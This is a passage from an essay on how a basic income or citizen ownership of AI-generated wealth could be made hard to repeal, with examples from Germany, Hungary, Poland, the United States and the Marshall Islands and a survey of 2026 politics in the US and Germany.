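A legislature can cut a cash payment in an ordinary budget, as Alaska's did, but a constitutional right is harder to remove. In the United States, 38 of the 50 states must ratify an amendment, so 13 could block the repeal of a constitutional basic income. The same rule would make it very hard to add a basic income to the constitution.

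Germany, for example, has had the principle of a welfare state in its constitution since 1949, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, and parliament may not remove it by amendment. In 2010 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state must guarantee everyone the minimum needed for a dignified life. This guarantee is much stronger than the protection American pensioners have, but it covers only people in need, so a government could still replace a basic income with a means-tested benefit.

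Citizens' property is also harder to take than a future payment because many constitutions require compensation, but governments have found ways around that requirement. In 2010 Hungary told people with private pension accounts that they would lose future state pension rights unless they returned to the state system. Nearly all did, and the state took over roughly $14 billion. Poland moved about half of the assets in its private pension funds to the state in 2014. Voters did not stop either government, even though the accounts were in their own names.

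Off switches would be the hardest to take back because citizens could use them as soon as a government tried, which also makes them dangerous.

Irwin and colleagues suggest that the token tax could wait until AI produces transformative growth, which would make it easier to pass because companies would pay nothing at first. A further weakness of this delay is that nobody would be receiving the money yet, so few people would notice if a legislature repealed the tax. A small payment that began at once would give millions of recipients a reason to defend it. Shares distributed at once would also give people something to defend, because citizens would have votes in companies long before the dividends were worth much.

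Owners can act early too. California's new ban on taxing financial assets will bind legislators even if automation later turns most voters into recipients.

### Where politics stood at the end of 2026

Technology executives are among the best-known supporters of universal payments. In an article for BIEN, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) reports that Altman has proposed that people own a share of the productivity AI generates, and that Elon Musk has argued for a government-funded "Universal High Income". Altman's idea resembles basic capital, while Musk's would leave recipients dependent on the government for the money, however high the payment.

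Mureithi worries that a guaranteed payment could help powerful companies win public acceptance for disruption while they keep the gains. The executives' support doesn't show that they would accept the taxes needed to fund a large payment. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year.

Altman also helped to fund OpenResearch's trial of such a payment. About 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked around 1.3 to 1.4 hours less each week than the comparison group. This is evidence that most people keep working. The trial couldn't test whether a permanent payment would survive politically, because it had a fixed budget and a planned end.

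In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that AI could fundamentally change work and that basic income deserves serious consideration, according to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026). His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, went further, suggesting that an unconditional basic income could cushion the disruption. In October, *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reported that he was still considering the idea.

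Merz's earlier positions leave little room for a basic income. In 2025 he said that Germany could no longer finance its existing welfare state from what its economy produced, DW reported. He also ruled out tax rises, according to IamExpat's *Merz rules out introducing wealth tax in Germany*. In a speech that year, published by the German Federal Government as *We want to convey courage and confidence*, he promised "basic income support" for people who "really need our welfare state", which is not a basic income in BIEN's sense. Paying €1,000 a month to all 84 million residents would cost about €1 trillion a year, roughly twice the federal budget.

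Merz's coalition was still divided over welfare reform in June 2026, and the far-right AfD led the polls. Andrea Nahles, the head of the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number. A government that accepts this forecast has no urgent reason to prepare for a population without wages. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German group that campaigns for basic income, argues that the payment should be in place before any labour market crisis.

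The 2025 US budget act includes a program that resembles a very small version of basic capital. It gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028, in an account that must invest in a fund of American shares. Children normally can't withdraw the money before the year they turn 18. If it grows by 7% a year, it will be worth about $3,400 by then. The fund's managers will vote the shares, so the children will own a little capital but have no control over the companies.

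No country has permanently implemented a basic income, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. The closest case is probably the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, which began paying every resident citizen about $200 every three months in late 2025. That meets BIEN's definition, though it is far too little to live on. The money comes from a trust fund built up under agreements with the United States, which gets exclusive military access to the islands and a missile test range there in return. The islanders do little of the work that produces the money, but their government controls land and sea that the United States wants.
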